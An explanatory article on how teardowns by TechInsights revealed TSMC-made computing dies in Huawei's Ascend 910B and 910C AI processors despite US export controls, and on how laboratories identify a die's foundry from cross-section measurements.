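# The discovery of TSMC-made dies in Huawei's Ascend AI processors

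## What is an Ascend processor, and why was TSMC barred from making it?

Ascend is a line of AI processors designed by Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, which pays other companies to manufacture the silicon. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they are among the most advanced AI chips of any Chinese firm and likely the most widely deployed. TSMC of Taiwan openly made the first Ascend processors until US export controls stopped it in September 2020. Outside observers came to assume that SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, had taken over. In October 2024 it became known that the analysis firm TechInsights had opened a newer Ascend and found TSMC silicon inside.

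Analysts often use the capacity of Chinese factories to estimate how many AI chips China can make. These estimates omit silicon made in Taiwan. The size of the error depends on how many pieces of silicon go into each processor and how many of them work.

### From design to circuit board

Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, HiSilicon, lays out the circuit of an Ascend processor with specialised software. Only American companies have mature software for designing chips of this class, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, an autumn 2023 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. HiSilicon then sends the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC, which pioneered that business in 1987, is the world's largest dedicated foundry, and SMIC is China's most advanced.

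A foundry's factories, called fabs, make chips on wafers, which are round slices of silicon, here 300 mm across. Machines build up the circuit layer by layer, printing each pattern with light. SMIC's most advanced chips in 2023 took more than 60 printed layers, according to *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023), a report from the consultancy SemiAnalysis.

Each foundry has its own processes, which are its recipes for making transistors and the wiring above them. TSMC's N7 and N7+ and SMIC's N+1 and N+2 all belong to the 7-nanometre class. The number is a label for a generation, not the size of any one part, and processes in the same class can differ considerably. N7+ uses extreme ultraviolet light, which makes production faster and more reliable. SMIC cannot use it because the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines, and the Dutch government has kept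 them out of China.

The foundry makes many copies of the circuit on one wafer, then cuts the wafer into dies, rectangles of silicon with one circuit each. The main die of the first Ascend measured 31.25 by 14.6 mm, or 456 square millimetres, and CSET calculated that about 120 of them fit on a wafer. Some dies never work because a speck of dust or a printing fault has ruined part of the circuit. The share that works is called the yield. A designer can raise the yield by making dies that are still usable with some damage. An AI die consists largely of repeated computing units called cores, so Huawei can switch off a faulty core and sell the die as a slightly weaker model.

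When running AI models, processors of this class sit idle unless data arrives very fast. They therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. The stacks sit right beside the computing die, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Both rest on an interposer, usually another piece of silicon, whose dense copper wiring joins them through thousands of connections. The assembled unit is called a package. Assembly has its own yield, and a failed package can waste good dies and memory.

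The package then goes onto a board. TechInsights, for example, obtained the processor for its *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* from an Atlas 300T, an accelerator card that Huawei sells for servers. People use the word "chip" for both the bare die and the finished package, so a count of chips can be ambiguous.

### The 910, the 910B and the 910C

Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in 2019. TSMC made the chip's computing die on its N7+ process. The package also held four HBM stacks and a smaller input/output die made on an older 16-nanometre process.

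The 910B first appeared in technical documents in October 2022, though CSET doubts that Huawei marketed it to outsiders before early 2023. The name suggests a minor revision, and the silicon was in fact new. Huawei gave each core a second unit for vector arithmetic and enlarged the main on-chip memory from 32 to 192 megabytes. The die grew to about 665 square millimetres, the figure in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's quad-chiplet rival for Nvidia's Rubin AI GPUs could use packaging tech*. Peak performance on paper rose from 320 to 400 trillion operations a second, with fewer cores switched on. (There is also an "Ascend 910 B", with a space, which is a model of the 2019 chip.)

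Huawei put two computing dies in one package for the 910C. XPU.pub's *Huawei's Ascend 910C and 384-NPU CloudMatrix Fill China's AI Void* describes it as essentially two 910Bs together, with twice the memory. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a technical paper on Huawei's largest system at the time, confirms that the processor has two identical computing dies, which share eight memory stacks. The paper calls the processor "Ascend 910", without the "C".

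| | Ascend 910 | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2019 | 2022 (first documents) | 2024 |
| Computing dies per package | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Area of each computing die | 456 mm² | about 665 mm² | about 665 mm² |
| Active cores | 30–32 | 20–25 | 24 on each die |
| HBM stacks | 4 | 4 (one model has 2) | 8 |

A million dies of the newer design could become a million 910Bs or half a million 910Cs, before any losses in assembly. An estimate in dies can therefore be twice an estimate in processors even when both describe the same output.

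### How the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC

The US imposed the controls in three steps. The first was *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office of the US Department of Commerce. The Entity List names foreign parties to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. The rule took effect on 16 May 2019 and added Huawei and 68 affiliates, including HiSilicon. Officials were to refuse licence applications by default. The Bureau justified the listing by citing an indictment that accused Huawei of breaking US sanctions on Iran.

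The listing did little to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. It covered goods "subject to" US export regulations, and chips made in Taiwan by a Taiwanese company generally were not. Huawei responded by designing more of its own chips to replace American ones and having foreign foundries make them. Industry sources told CSIS that US suppliers were losing sales to these replacements. However, the foundries depended heavily on American equipment.

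The second step, a rule that the Bureau published in the Federal Register (2020) in May 2020, used that dependence. It required a US licence to ship a foreign-made chip to Huawei if the fab relied on equipment derived from specified US technology and the design came from Huawei or a listed affiliate. Testing equipment counted too if it was essential to production. The rule covered every foundry that could have made an Ascend, because CSIS reports that no 7-nanometre fab runs without controlled US technology. Foundries could still ship chips already in production on 15 May until midnight on 14 September.

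That version still let Huawei buy chips that somebody else had designed. In August the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) dropped the condition about the design. The control then applied whenever Huawei was a party to the deal, whether as purchaser, intermediary or end user, and whenever the chip would go into something that Huawei made or ordered. On paper, therefore, Huawei could not avoid the rule by ordering in another company's name. But the control applied only where there was "knowledge" of Huawei's part in the transaction, and a foundry has limited knowledge of its customers' customers.

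TSMC's public statements from that year match the deadlines. Its chairman, Mark Liu, told investors in July that the company had taken no new Huawei orders since 15 May, according to Caixin Global's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under US Sanctions* (2020). In August the head of Huawei's consumer business, Richard Yu, said production of its high-end Kirin phone chips would end on 15 September. Fortune (2020) reported that Huawei had no replacement for TSMC. TSMC stated in its 2020 annual report that it had shipped nothing to Huawei since 15 September.

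Huawei kept selling Ascends after that date, but this did not prove that it had a new manufacturer. It had bought heavily while it still could, and CSIS mentions rumours of a large stock of the original 910. The 910B, however, needed a die that had not existed in 2019, so a foundry must have made one for it.

### Why observers credited SMIC

With TSMC barred, SMIC looked like the only candidate to make the new Ascend. heise online's *Chinese chips* said that TSMC had made the old Ascend but could no longer produce for Huawei, and that SMIC was apparently making the new one. The US rule also covered SMIC, and CSIS thought SMIC was breaking it, but a state-backed Chinese foundry had reasons to supply Huawei anyway that a Taiwanese one did not.

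SMIC also had a suitable process. It was selling 7-nanometre-class chips by July 2022 at the latest. The first were for cryptocurrency mining and had simple circuits with little dense memory. On 29 August 2023, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone built around the Kirin 9000S, a full smartphone processor with a built-in 5G modem that SMIC had made on its N+2 process. Huawei's sales projections for 2023 implied some 20 million phones with the new chips. Patel and colleagues judged N+2 "a true 7nm process" in density and dismissed claims of a 10 per cent yield as nonsense. After the launch, it was hard to argue that SMIC could not make such chips in volume.

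CSET's 2024 study of the Ascend line, published before the TechInsights finding, cited earlier reports and described the 910B as "believed to be" a product of SMIC's N+2 process. The study offered two possible reasons why the 910B had fewer active cores than the 910. SMIC's yield might be so poor that Huawei had to switch off many cores, or Huawei might have chosen a smaller die to get more dies from SMIC's scarce wafers. Both explanations assume that SMIC made the 910B. The second can be ruled out because the 910B's die was nearly 50% larger than the 910's.

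Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* compared photographs of the two dies and treated the larger die's size as a sign that SMIC had made it, because SMIC's process was probably less dense than TSMC's. The article named the process as N+1, while CSET named it as N+2. The low core count and large die were both consistent with SMIC having made the chip, but neither was evidence for it, because the die would have looked the same if Huawei had wanted more memory on it and had room for fewer cores.

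### A phone chip is a weak guide to an AI chip

CSIS assumed that a wafer holds 550 Kirin 9000S dies, which works out at roughly 110 square millimetres each, a sixth of the area of the 910B's die. Defects land more or less at random across a wafer, so a die with six times the area has six times as many defects on average, and each defect spoils six times as much silicon. In the simplest model, the yield is *e*^(−*AD*), where *A* is the area of the die and *D* is the average number of defects per unit of area, so yield falls exponentially as dies grow.

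By September 2023, Patel and colleagues had heard that SMIC's defect density was about 0.14, presumably per square centimetre, the usual unit. At that density, the formula gives a yield of 86 per cent for the phone chip and 39 per cent for a die of 665 square millimetres. At the time, CSIS's industry sources put SMIC's yield at about 50 per cent. If that figure was for the phone chip, and random defects caused all the losses, the defect density was about 0.63, and fewer than 2 in 100 of the large dies would have had no defects.

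Neither source ran this calculation for the Ascend, and it understates the usable yield in one respect, because a 910B with several dead cores can still be sold. Some of the failures behind the 50 per cent figure may also have been chips that worked but ran too slowly or too hot, problems that depend less on die size. Still, both figures were credible estimates for the same process in the same month, and they imply Ascend yields ranging from workable to almost zero. An analyst who knew that SMIC could make millions of phone chips could therefore infer very little about how many large AI dies it could deliver.

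The 910B also does not fit well with the timetable the same two sources gave. CSIS noted that AI chips usually move to a new process about two years after phone chips do, because the defect rate has come down by then. Patel and colleagues likewise expected SMIC to manage large dies for AI "in two years", or around autumn 2025. Yet the 910B was in Huawei's documents ten months before the Mate 60 Pro went on sale. This timing was a reason to wonder whether someone other than SMIC was making the dies, but it was hardly proof, because a chip can appear in documents long before it exists in quantity.

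Huawei reduced the size of its two dies from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400 for the Ascend 950 of 2026. Epoch AI expects this processor to depend much more on SMIC, and thinks yield is the likely reason for the smaller dies.

Few people may have suspected TSMC, partly because the idea seemed absurd. Even when the first reports of TSMC's involvement appeared in October 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* called it "impossible" for Huawei to get such a complex design past the foundry through an intermediary. The belief that SMIC made the dies has also persisted. Lockwood's online notes on the Ascend line, which cover events up to September 2026, still list SMIC's N+2 as the source of the 910C's dies.

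## What did the teardowns of 2024 and 2025 find?

The Ottawa firm TechInsights found TSMC-made computing dies in the Ascend 910B in 2024 and in the 910C in 2025. It sells its full analyses to subscribers, so the public knows them mainly through the press. The press reports of 2024 relied heavily on anonymous sources. Those reports agree that TSMC made the dies but are less consistent about dates. Some readers have since confused TechInsights' finding with a separate claim about who ordered the dies.

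### How the finding came out

TechInsights bought an Atlas 300T A2, a Huawei accelerator card, and ground down its processor to examine the silicon, according to heise online's *Surprise*. Asia Times dates the resulting report to 9 October 2024. Freifeld (2024) wrote in the Reuters article *Exclusive-TSMC told US of chip in Huawei product after TechInsights finding* that TechInsights had told TSMC of its finding before publishing, which prompted TSMC to notify the US Commerce Department.

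By 11 October TSMC had linked the die to one of its customers. A Taiwanese official told AFP that TSMC discovered that day that chips made for a "specific customer" had ended up with Huawei. *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024), an AFP story published by Fortune, reports that TSMC stopped shipping to the customer and informed the US and Taiwanese governments. Taiwan's economic ministry said the customer had been with TSMC since before the 2020 deadline, but TSMC had not told the ministry the customer's name.

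On 18 October The Information, a technology news site, reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether TSMC had made AI or smartphone chips for Huawei. TSMC said on 21 October that it had contacted the department on its own initiative. The next day the Financial Times, Reuters and Bloomberg published slightly different accounts. The Financial Times' *TSMC says it alerted US to potential violation* described a "potential attempt" to have TSMC make AI chips for Huawei by ordering a processor that resembled one of Huawei's. Reuters and Bloomberg reported that a TSMC die was already inside a Huawei product.

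SiliconANGLE's *TSMC notifies US of potential attempt to make Huawei chip* (2024) presented both versions without endorsing either. The difference matters because TSMC could have caught an "attempt" in time. Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC had uncovered the plan and refused the work. But if TSMC had to halt shipments to the customer, it must already have been supplying them.

The report's publication date is also unclear. Freifeld wrote on 22 October that TechInsights had yet to publish it, and Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* described it as not public. Both fit Asia Times' date of 9 October if that was when the firm finished the report or released it to subscribers. In every account, TSMC went to the US government before the press had the story but only after an outside laboratory had found the die, and TSMC's own checks on customers had not caught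 the problem.

Officials from the Bureau of Industry and Security met TSMC executives in mid-October to discuss whether distributors could give China access to restricted technology. One of Bloomberg's sources said the TechInsights report did not come up, even though TSMC had apparently notified the Commerce Department by then.

### The die and the package

heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators* gives the fullest public account of the technical findings. The package contained a main computing die, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a silicon interposer. TechInsights concluded that the main die was made with N7HPC, a variant of TSMC's N7 process for chips that run at high clock speeds.

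In July 2024 TechInsights' *Featured Report Analysis* had listed the original Ascend 910 under N7+, so the firm had not simply opened a renamed 910. A high-speed process is also consistent with CSET's earlier analysis, which attributed half of the 910B's on-paper performance gain over the 910 to a higher clock speed.

The most likely mistake would have been to confuse TSMC's work with SMIC's. According to heise online, SMIC had copied TSMC's earlier 7-nanometre technology, which does not use extreme ultraviolet light, and N7HPC comes from the same family. But TechInsights had already examined a SMIC chip of this class, the Kirin 9000S phone processor, and clearly attributed it to SMIC, so it knew what SMIC's version looked like.

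The analysts suspected that the processors were packaged in China using a copy of CoWoS-S, TSMC's technique for mounting dies and memory on a silicon interposer. The packaging closely resembled CoWoS-S and differed from Samsung's and Intel's methods, partly in its use of epoxy. heise online mentioned JCET as a Chinese company that specialises in packaging, but had no evidence that JCET did this job. If the analysts are right, Huawei received bare dies, which it could store before deciding whether to put one in a 910B or two in a 910C.

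### How TSMC and Huawei replied

TSMC said that it was a law-abiding company, that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020 and that it knew of no investigation into itself. Huawei told Bloomberg that it had not "produced any chips via TSMC" since the US tightened its rules in 2020. Both statements are about direct dealings between the two companies, so TSMC's could be accurate even if it made the die, as long as a third company ordered it. Huawei's wording is a little broader, but it also leaves room for chips that another company had produced through TSMC.

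Huawei also said that it "has never launched the 910B chip". Whether it did has no bearing on who made the die. Bloomberg found no official launch event, so the statement seems to be true in a narrow sense, but the chip was certainly on the market. The Chinese company iFlytek unveiled a server containing it in August 2023, and the research firm TrendForce counted more than 1,000 units ordered by Baidu that year. CSET found it offered through Huawei's cloud service. heise online could find no official documentation for the chip or the card, but CSET had taken specifications from Huawei's technical documents.

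The Commerce Department would not comment on whether it was investigating. One of the Financial Times' sources said there was no suggestion of a malicious violation by TSMC, and another expected an inquiry to be "related" to the company without focusing on it.

### Old stock or recent production?

At first nobody outside TSMC could say when it had made the die. Heise online listed three possibilities: Huawei was using dies it had stored since 2020, TSMC was still producing for Huawei directly or through another company, or SMIC had learned to copy TSMC's process more exactly than anyone expected. Tom's Hardware also raised the possibility that the US had granted TSMC a licence.

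It was reasonable to guess that the dies were old stock. Huawei had bought heavily from TSMC before the ban, and its Qingyun L540 laptop, launched in late 2023, had a 5-nanometre processor that TSMC had made in 2020. Bloomberg could not establish whether Huawei had designed or ordered the 910B before the ban. However, Tom's Hardware found it hard to believe that Huawei had stored enough processors to sell more than half a million in 2024 alone.

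An order through another company also seemed doubtful, because a foundry sees the designs it manufactures. heise online thought TSMC would have recognised an Ascend design unless it differed too much from the 910, which TSMC had once built. The 910B arguably did, since Huawei had redesigned so much of the die.

TSMC's response largely settled the question, because it would have had no reason to cut off a customer over dies that it had legally sold to Huawei before the ban, that SMIC had made, or that a US licence had covered. A year later, TSMC stated that it had stopped making and shipping this die in October 2024. Production had therefore continued long after the ban, though this does not establish when it began.

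### Who ordered the dies?

TechInsights established that TSMC made the die, but the teardown could not show who had paid for it, because that information is in TSMC's order records. On 26 October, in a Reuters story carried by Republic World (2024), two people who knew about the orders said that the Chinese design firm Sophgo had ordered chips from TSMC that matched the one in the 910B. Reuters could not determine how the chip had then reached Huawei.

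The following day, Sophgo denied doing any direct or indirect business with Huawei and said it had sent TSMC a detailed report to prove this. Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines whose co-founder had started Sophgo, also denied involvement.

In October 2024, the evidence that TSMC had made the die was much stronger than the evidence that Sophgo had ordered it. Any competent laboratory could buy the same card and check TechInsights' result, but only TSMC, or someone with access to its records, could check whether Sophgo's order matched the die.

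### The 910C: the same die again

Huawei began mass shipments of the 910C in 2025. In April that year, SemiAnalysis wrote that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired samples of both the 910B and the 910C, and that all of them contained TSMC dies. On 25 August, TechInsights (2025) confirmed that it had received a 910C and finished its initial analyses, but it released the results only to subscribers. The announcement also confirmed that the firm had analysed the die and package of a 910B in 2024.

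TechInsights released the main results on 3 October in a statement that was the basis for Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The firm had examined several 910Cs and concluded that TSMC had made the computing dies. The memory was HBM2E, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory that CSET had already listed for the 910B. It came from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, whose parts were in two different samples.

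It was unclear when and how Huawei had obtained the memory. SK Hynix told Bloomberg that it had ended all transactions with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions, and Samsung said it had no business relationships with the entities named in the US rules. Neither company ruled out that a customer had passed its products on, and TSMC had left the same possibility open in 2024. Huawei did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, which came during a week-long Chinese holiday.

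TSMC gave a more informative answer than it had a year earlier. It said the 910C appeared to use the die that TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a later or more advanced one. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* also quoted the statement. A newer die would have meant that Huawei had found another way to have dies made at TSMC after the company cut off the customer. The answer put TSMC on record as the manufacturer, which its earlier statements had avoided, so the teardown result no longer depends on TechInsights alone.

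The published teardown results give no manufacturing date for the dies, and TSMC's statement implies only that it made them no later than October 2024, the month of the 910B analysis it was referring to. Some reposts have garbled this. A summary in KevinK's forum thread, *TechInsights Teardown*, gives October 2024 as the month TSMC made the dies. It also claims, with no better basis, that TSMC made them before it stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, which contradicts the October date. One reader of the thread accepted the October date and concluded that TSMC had been deliberately ignoring an obvious front for Huawei.

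### What became of the SMIC attribution?

The teardowns undermined CSET's suggestion that poor yields at SMIC explained the 910B's low core count. That explanation assumed the die had 32 cores, but photographs published by Kurnalsalts and reproduced in Tom's Hardware appear to show only 25. By CSET's own count, the top model originally had all 25 enabled, so Huawei had at least planned to sell dies with no faulty cores.

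Tom's Hardware nevertheless attributed the die in these photographs to SMIC because of its size, in an article that seems to have appeared after the October finding. It thought the other explanation for the size, that HiSilicon had greatly enhanced the cores, was unlikely. If TSMC made the die, most of the extra area probably comes from the design, including the much larger memory, though some may come from the process, since N7HPC belongs to an older branch than N7+. A photograph of the layout is poor evidence of the manufacturer, which laboratories identify from much finer structures.

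Some outlets continued to credit SMIC with making the chips after the evidence no longer supported it. In 2025, Tom's Hardware still claimed in *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* that TSMC had nothing to do with the 910B and 910C. Notebookcheck reported the TSMC dies inside the 910C but said in the same article that Huawei was producing the chip at SMIC.

SMIC also made Ascend dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) included dies from both foundries in its estimate of Ascend output for 2024 and 2025. This does not conflict with the teardowns, because a handful of samples can easily miss a second supplier. If five processors picked at random all contained TSMC dies, SMIC's share of the total could still be as high as 45 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. With ten samples, the limit is about 26 per cent. SemiAnalysis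 did not say how many processors the laboratories had opened, and there is no reason to think anyone picked them at random. Samples bought early would also miss any later shift to SMIC.

In its first report, Bloomberg took the finding as a sign that China was still struggling to make advanced chips reliably and in sufficient numbers. This is plausible, but the die cannot show it, because Huawei had good reason to use TSMC's dies for as long as it could get them, however well SMIC was doing. Judging how much of Huawei's output depended on TSMC requires knowing how many dies TSMC delivered.

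## How can a laboratory tell which factory made a die?

All dies that a foundry makes on a given process share the same basic dimensions, such as the spacing of the transistors and of the thinnest wires above them. Another foundry's process has different dimensions, even if both companies sell their processes as "7-nanometre". To find out who made an unknown die, a laboratory cuts through it, measures these dimensions under an electron microscope and compares them with those of chips whose maker it already knows. The steps before the cut mostly identify the chip and reveal little about its maker.

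### Reaching the bare die

The analyst first obtains a sample and records where it came from, because only that record links the silicon to a product. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, n+2) Transistor Characterization Analysis*, a report on Huawei's 2023 phone processor, lists the phone the chip came from, its marking (Hi36A0 GFCV120) and the package size to a hundredth of a millimetre. A processor still soldered to a Huawei card is better evidence than a loose one from a dealer, who could have relabelled it.

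X-rays then show what is inside the package while it is still intact. Torrance and James describe in *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering* how their Ottawa laboratory, Chipworks, examined the memory in an Apple iPod nano. Each apparent memory chip turned out to be two stacked packages with four dies in each. Counting an Ascend's computing dies at this step would be enough to tell a 910B from a 910C.

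Next the analyst removes the package. Acid dissolves plastic packages without damaging the die. Some packages hold several dies under a single metal lid. The lid can be milled off, according to *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on taking hardware apart.

The bare die often carries a part number. TechInsights' *Apple iPhone 7 Teardown* reports that Apple's A10 processor was marked TMGK98, which identified it as the successor to the A9, marked TMGK96. TechInsights confirmed separately that the process was TSMC's. Markings gave a similar clue in 2023, when the Kirin 9000S had different "GFCV" numbers from the earlier Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made, according to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process Advanced CMOS Essentials*.

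But the designer chooses a die's markings, so a company with something to hide could change them or leave them out. It would still have to accept the dimensions set by the foundry's process.

### What a photograph of the layout shows

A modern die has a layer of transistors at the bottom and a dozen or more layers of wiring on top. To see the whole circuit, technicians etch and polish away one layer at a time, keeping the surface flat, and photograph what lies underneath. Torrance and James's laboratory had more than a hundred recipes for this because materials and thicknesses vary widely between processes. Ordinary microscopes cannot resolve the smallest features of chips from about the 180-nanometre generation onward, so the laboratory uses a scanning electron microscope. Software then stitches thousands of small images into a map of each layer.

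The map shows how many cores the chip has, how large its memories are and where everything is. An analyst who knows Huawei's designs could recognise an Ascend from it. But the designer chooses this arrangement and can take it to more than one foundry.

In 2015, Apple had its A9 processor made at both Samsung and TSMC. AnandTech's *Dual Sourcing A9* explains that Apple had to lay the chip out twice, once for each foundry's design rules. Both versions had the same processor cores, graphics and memory interface, but Samsung's die measured 96 square millimetres and TSMC's 104.5. A photograph of either die would identify it as an A9, but an analyst could not use the 9 per cent difference in area to tell which foundry had made it unless someone had already matched each size to a foundry.

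Die area is an even poorer guide to the factory when the design has changed. TechInsights found that the Kirin 9000S measured 107 square millimetres and its predecessor 105, although Huawei had moved from TSMC's 5-nanometre process to SMIC's much less dense 7-nanometre one. The areas were similar because Huawei had also changed what was on the die.

Analysts can learn more about a process from photographs if the same block of circuitry appears on two chips. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, compared one of the processor cores in Huawei's Kirin 9020 with its nearly unchanged counterpart in the Kirin 9030. The newer core was about 22 per cent smaller, and they attributed most of this to a denser process. The comparison shows only that one process is denser than the other. Torrance and James write that pictures taken from above give limited information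 about the process and that cross-sections are the main source.

### Cutting across the die

Making a cross-section destroys the sample, so a laboratory prefers to have more than one. The security company IOActive (2024) describes the usual technique. The analyst deposits a protective metal cap over the region of interest, makes a rough cut nearby with an ion beam, and then makes a finer cut at the exact spot. An electron microscope can then image the exposed face. To see the smallest details, the analyst prepares a slice thin enough for an electron beam to pass through. The beam also makes the slice emit X-rays, which the analyst uses to identify the elements present.

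The transistors in a 7-nanometre-class chip are built on fins, thin upright ridges of silicon that carry the current. Strips called gates run across the fins and switch the current on and off. Layers of wiring above the transistors connect them. The lowest layer is called M0, the next M1, then M2 and so on.

Analysts mostly measure pitch, the distance from one fin, gate or wire to the same point on the next. Because these structures repeat, an analyst can measure across a row and divide by the number of structures, which is more accurate than measuring just one. Analysts usually start with fin pitch, gate pitch and minimum metal pitch (the tightest spacing of any wires on the chip). Cell height is also informative, because designers assemble logic from small standard cells of a fixed height. So is the area of a memory cell, which stores one bit and usually has six transistors. Foundries optimise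 this cell heavily because a chip contains millions of copies.

The analyst needs two cuts at right angles to get all of this. One of Ahmad and Wagner's cuts showed the fins and the even-numbered wiring layers, and the other showed the odd-numbered layers. Another cut, meant for the Kirin 9030's graphics processor, showed rows with three fins of one type and five of the other, which looked like very strange logic. Chemical analysis showed that they had cut into a neighboring block of memory by mistake. If they had missed this, they would have compared memory with another chip's logic and found a false difference between the processes.

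The last step is to compare the die's measurements with those of known processes. Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) point out in *CRESS* that measurements can identify a specific process only if the laboratory has a database of such references. TechInsights has been collecting them for years, and its collection includes an original Ascend 910 from TSMC's N7+ process. References for N7, TSMC's first 7-nanometre generation, are easy to find. Apple's A12, Qualcomm's Snapdragon 855 and Huawei's Kirin 980 all used it, and nobody disputes who made them.

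Software can do some of the matching. *Counterfeit Detection by Semiconductor Process Technology Inspection* (2023) describes a program that extracts the transistors' profile from images and calculates how much it differs from the profile expected of a process. The program judged all seven test samples correctly, but with so few samples, its true error rate could still be as high as 35 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

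### Why two 7-nanometre processes differ

Each foundry chooses its own dimensions for a process generation. AnandTech's *Apple’s A9 SoC Is Dual Sourced From Samsung & TSMC* attributes the differences to technical decisions made during development and to the problems each foundry runs into.

How to print the wires is one such decision. Neither N7 nor N+2 uses extreme ultraviolet light, and the older machines cannot print very fine lines directly. On N7, TSMC uses a single exposure only for wires at least 76 nanometres apart. To reach 40 nanometres, it prints guide lines at twice the final spacing, coats their sides and then removes the guides, leaving two thin lines for each guide. Repeating the process gives four lines per guide but adds steps and room for error. A foundry has to choose a method for each layer, and its choices affect how the wires line up with the gates.

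Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC's N+2 has three M1 wires for every two gates, while TSMC's N6, which is closely based on N7, has one for each gate. SMIC's arrangement gives designers more room for wiring inside a cell but makes the M1 layer harder to print.

A designer who moves a circuit from one foundry to the other therefore cannot keep the old layout. The new foundry's cells have a different height and different wiring positions, so the designer has to rebuild the circuit from them. The foundry may then adjust the shapes again before production. Even moving a design between two TSMC processes, from N7 to N7+, requires a new physical layout, according to the online encyclopedia WikiChip.

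The table compares N7 with SMIC's N+2 and its successor, N+3. The N7 dimensions come from WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells, 2nd Gen 7nm*, except for the ratio of wires to gates, which Ahmad and Wagner measured on N6. The SMIC dimensions also come from Ahmad and Wagner, who give some N+2 values only as percentage differences from N+3. The table converts these to nanometres.

| | TSMC N7 | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 |
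|---|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | 30 nm | for subscribers only | 30–32 nm |
| Gate pitch | 57 nm (dense cells) or 64 nm (fast cells) | about 63 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 240 nm (dense) or 300 nm (fast) | 252 nm | 228 nm |
| M0 pitch | 40 nm | about 40 nm | 32.5 nm |
| M2 pitch | 40 nm | about 42 nm | 40 nm |
| M3 pitch | 40 nm | 44 nm | 44 nm |
| M1 wires per gate | 1 to 1 (on N6) | 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 |
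| Densest memory cell | 0.027 µm² | about 0.032 µm² | about 0.026 µm² |

The converted values are consistent with one another. A gate pitch of 63 nanometres and an M1 pitch of 42 give exactly the reported ratio of three to two. Dividing the cell height of 252 by an M2 pitch of 42 gives six wiring tracks, and TechInsights had independently reported that the Kirin 9000S uses six-track cells. The memory-cell areas for SMIC are less certain, because Ahmad and Wagner estimated the N+3 figure from other dimensions.

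Some of the best-known dimensions do not reliably distinguish TSMC's dies from SMIC's. The minimum metal pitch is the same on TSMC's N7 and SMIC's N+2. The gate pitch differs by 6 nanometres if the TSMC chip uses dense cells, but by only 1 nanometre if it uses fast cells, as a high-speed AI processor might well do.

A one-nanometre difference in pitch is too small to identify a factory reliably. *The differences between 7nm nodes* (De Maesschalck, 2020) cites sources that disagree by more than that, giving gate pitches of 64 and 66 nanometres for TSMC's 10-nanometre generation. WikiChip Fuse reports that TSMC announced slightly tighter pitches for N7 than those in actual chips. Even an accurate measurement can mislead. Ahmad and Wagner measured an M2 pitch of about 43 nanometres on a TSMC N6 chip instead of the 40 they expected, probably because the wires in that spot were sparse. Taken alone,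 this measurement would have looked more like SMIC's N+2 than a TSMC process.

The other rows separate the two foundries better. N+2 has a different cell height from either kind of N7 cell, M3 wires spaced further apart and a memory cell almost a fifth larger. An analyst can find the ratio of M1 wires to gates by counting, without precise measurements. However, that ratio would not rule out every TSMC process, since N7+ also has three wires to two gates. An analyst needs the whole set of dimensions to identify the maker with confidence.

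Process variants from the same foundry can be harder to tell apart than processes from different foundries. TSMC's N7P, for example, has the same design rules as N7 and differs in subtler features such as the shape of the fins. According to heise online, TechInsights identified the process used for the 910B's main die as TSMC's N7HPC. The identification of TSMC is probably more reliable than that of the specific variant.

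### Two chips that pointed to SMIC

TechInsights used the same methods on the Kirin 9000S in September 2023 and concluded that SMIC had made it. The firm announced its result after 24 hours with the phone. It cited "various identifying features" on the die but did not say in the announcement which ones. The first measurements showed that the die was more advanced than SMIC's 14-nanometre process but had larger dimensions than 5-nanometre chips. The analysts then measured the gates, fins and lower wiring layers and concluded that the process was 7-nanometre class.

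Analysts could draw on earlier studies of SMIC's processes. TechInsights had already analysed N+1, SMIC's first process of this class, and found that its gates, wires and fins were all spaced more loosely than on TSMC's N7+ or Intel's 10-nanometre process, according to eeNews Europe. Patel and colleagues noted in 2023 that the pitches of SMIC's N+2 also differed from those of TSMC's 2018 process.

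TechInsights then used the Kirin 9000S as a reference for later chips. Huawei's Kirin 9020 was about 15 per cent larger than the Kirin 9010 before it, but TechInsights found that it had the same minimum features, upper wiring and critical dimensions as the Kirin 9000S. The firm therefore assigned the new chip to N+2, according to Wccftech.

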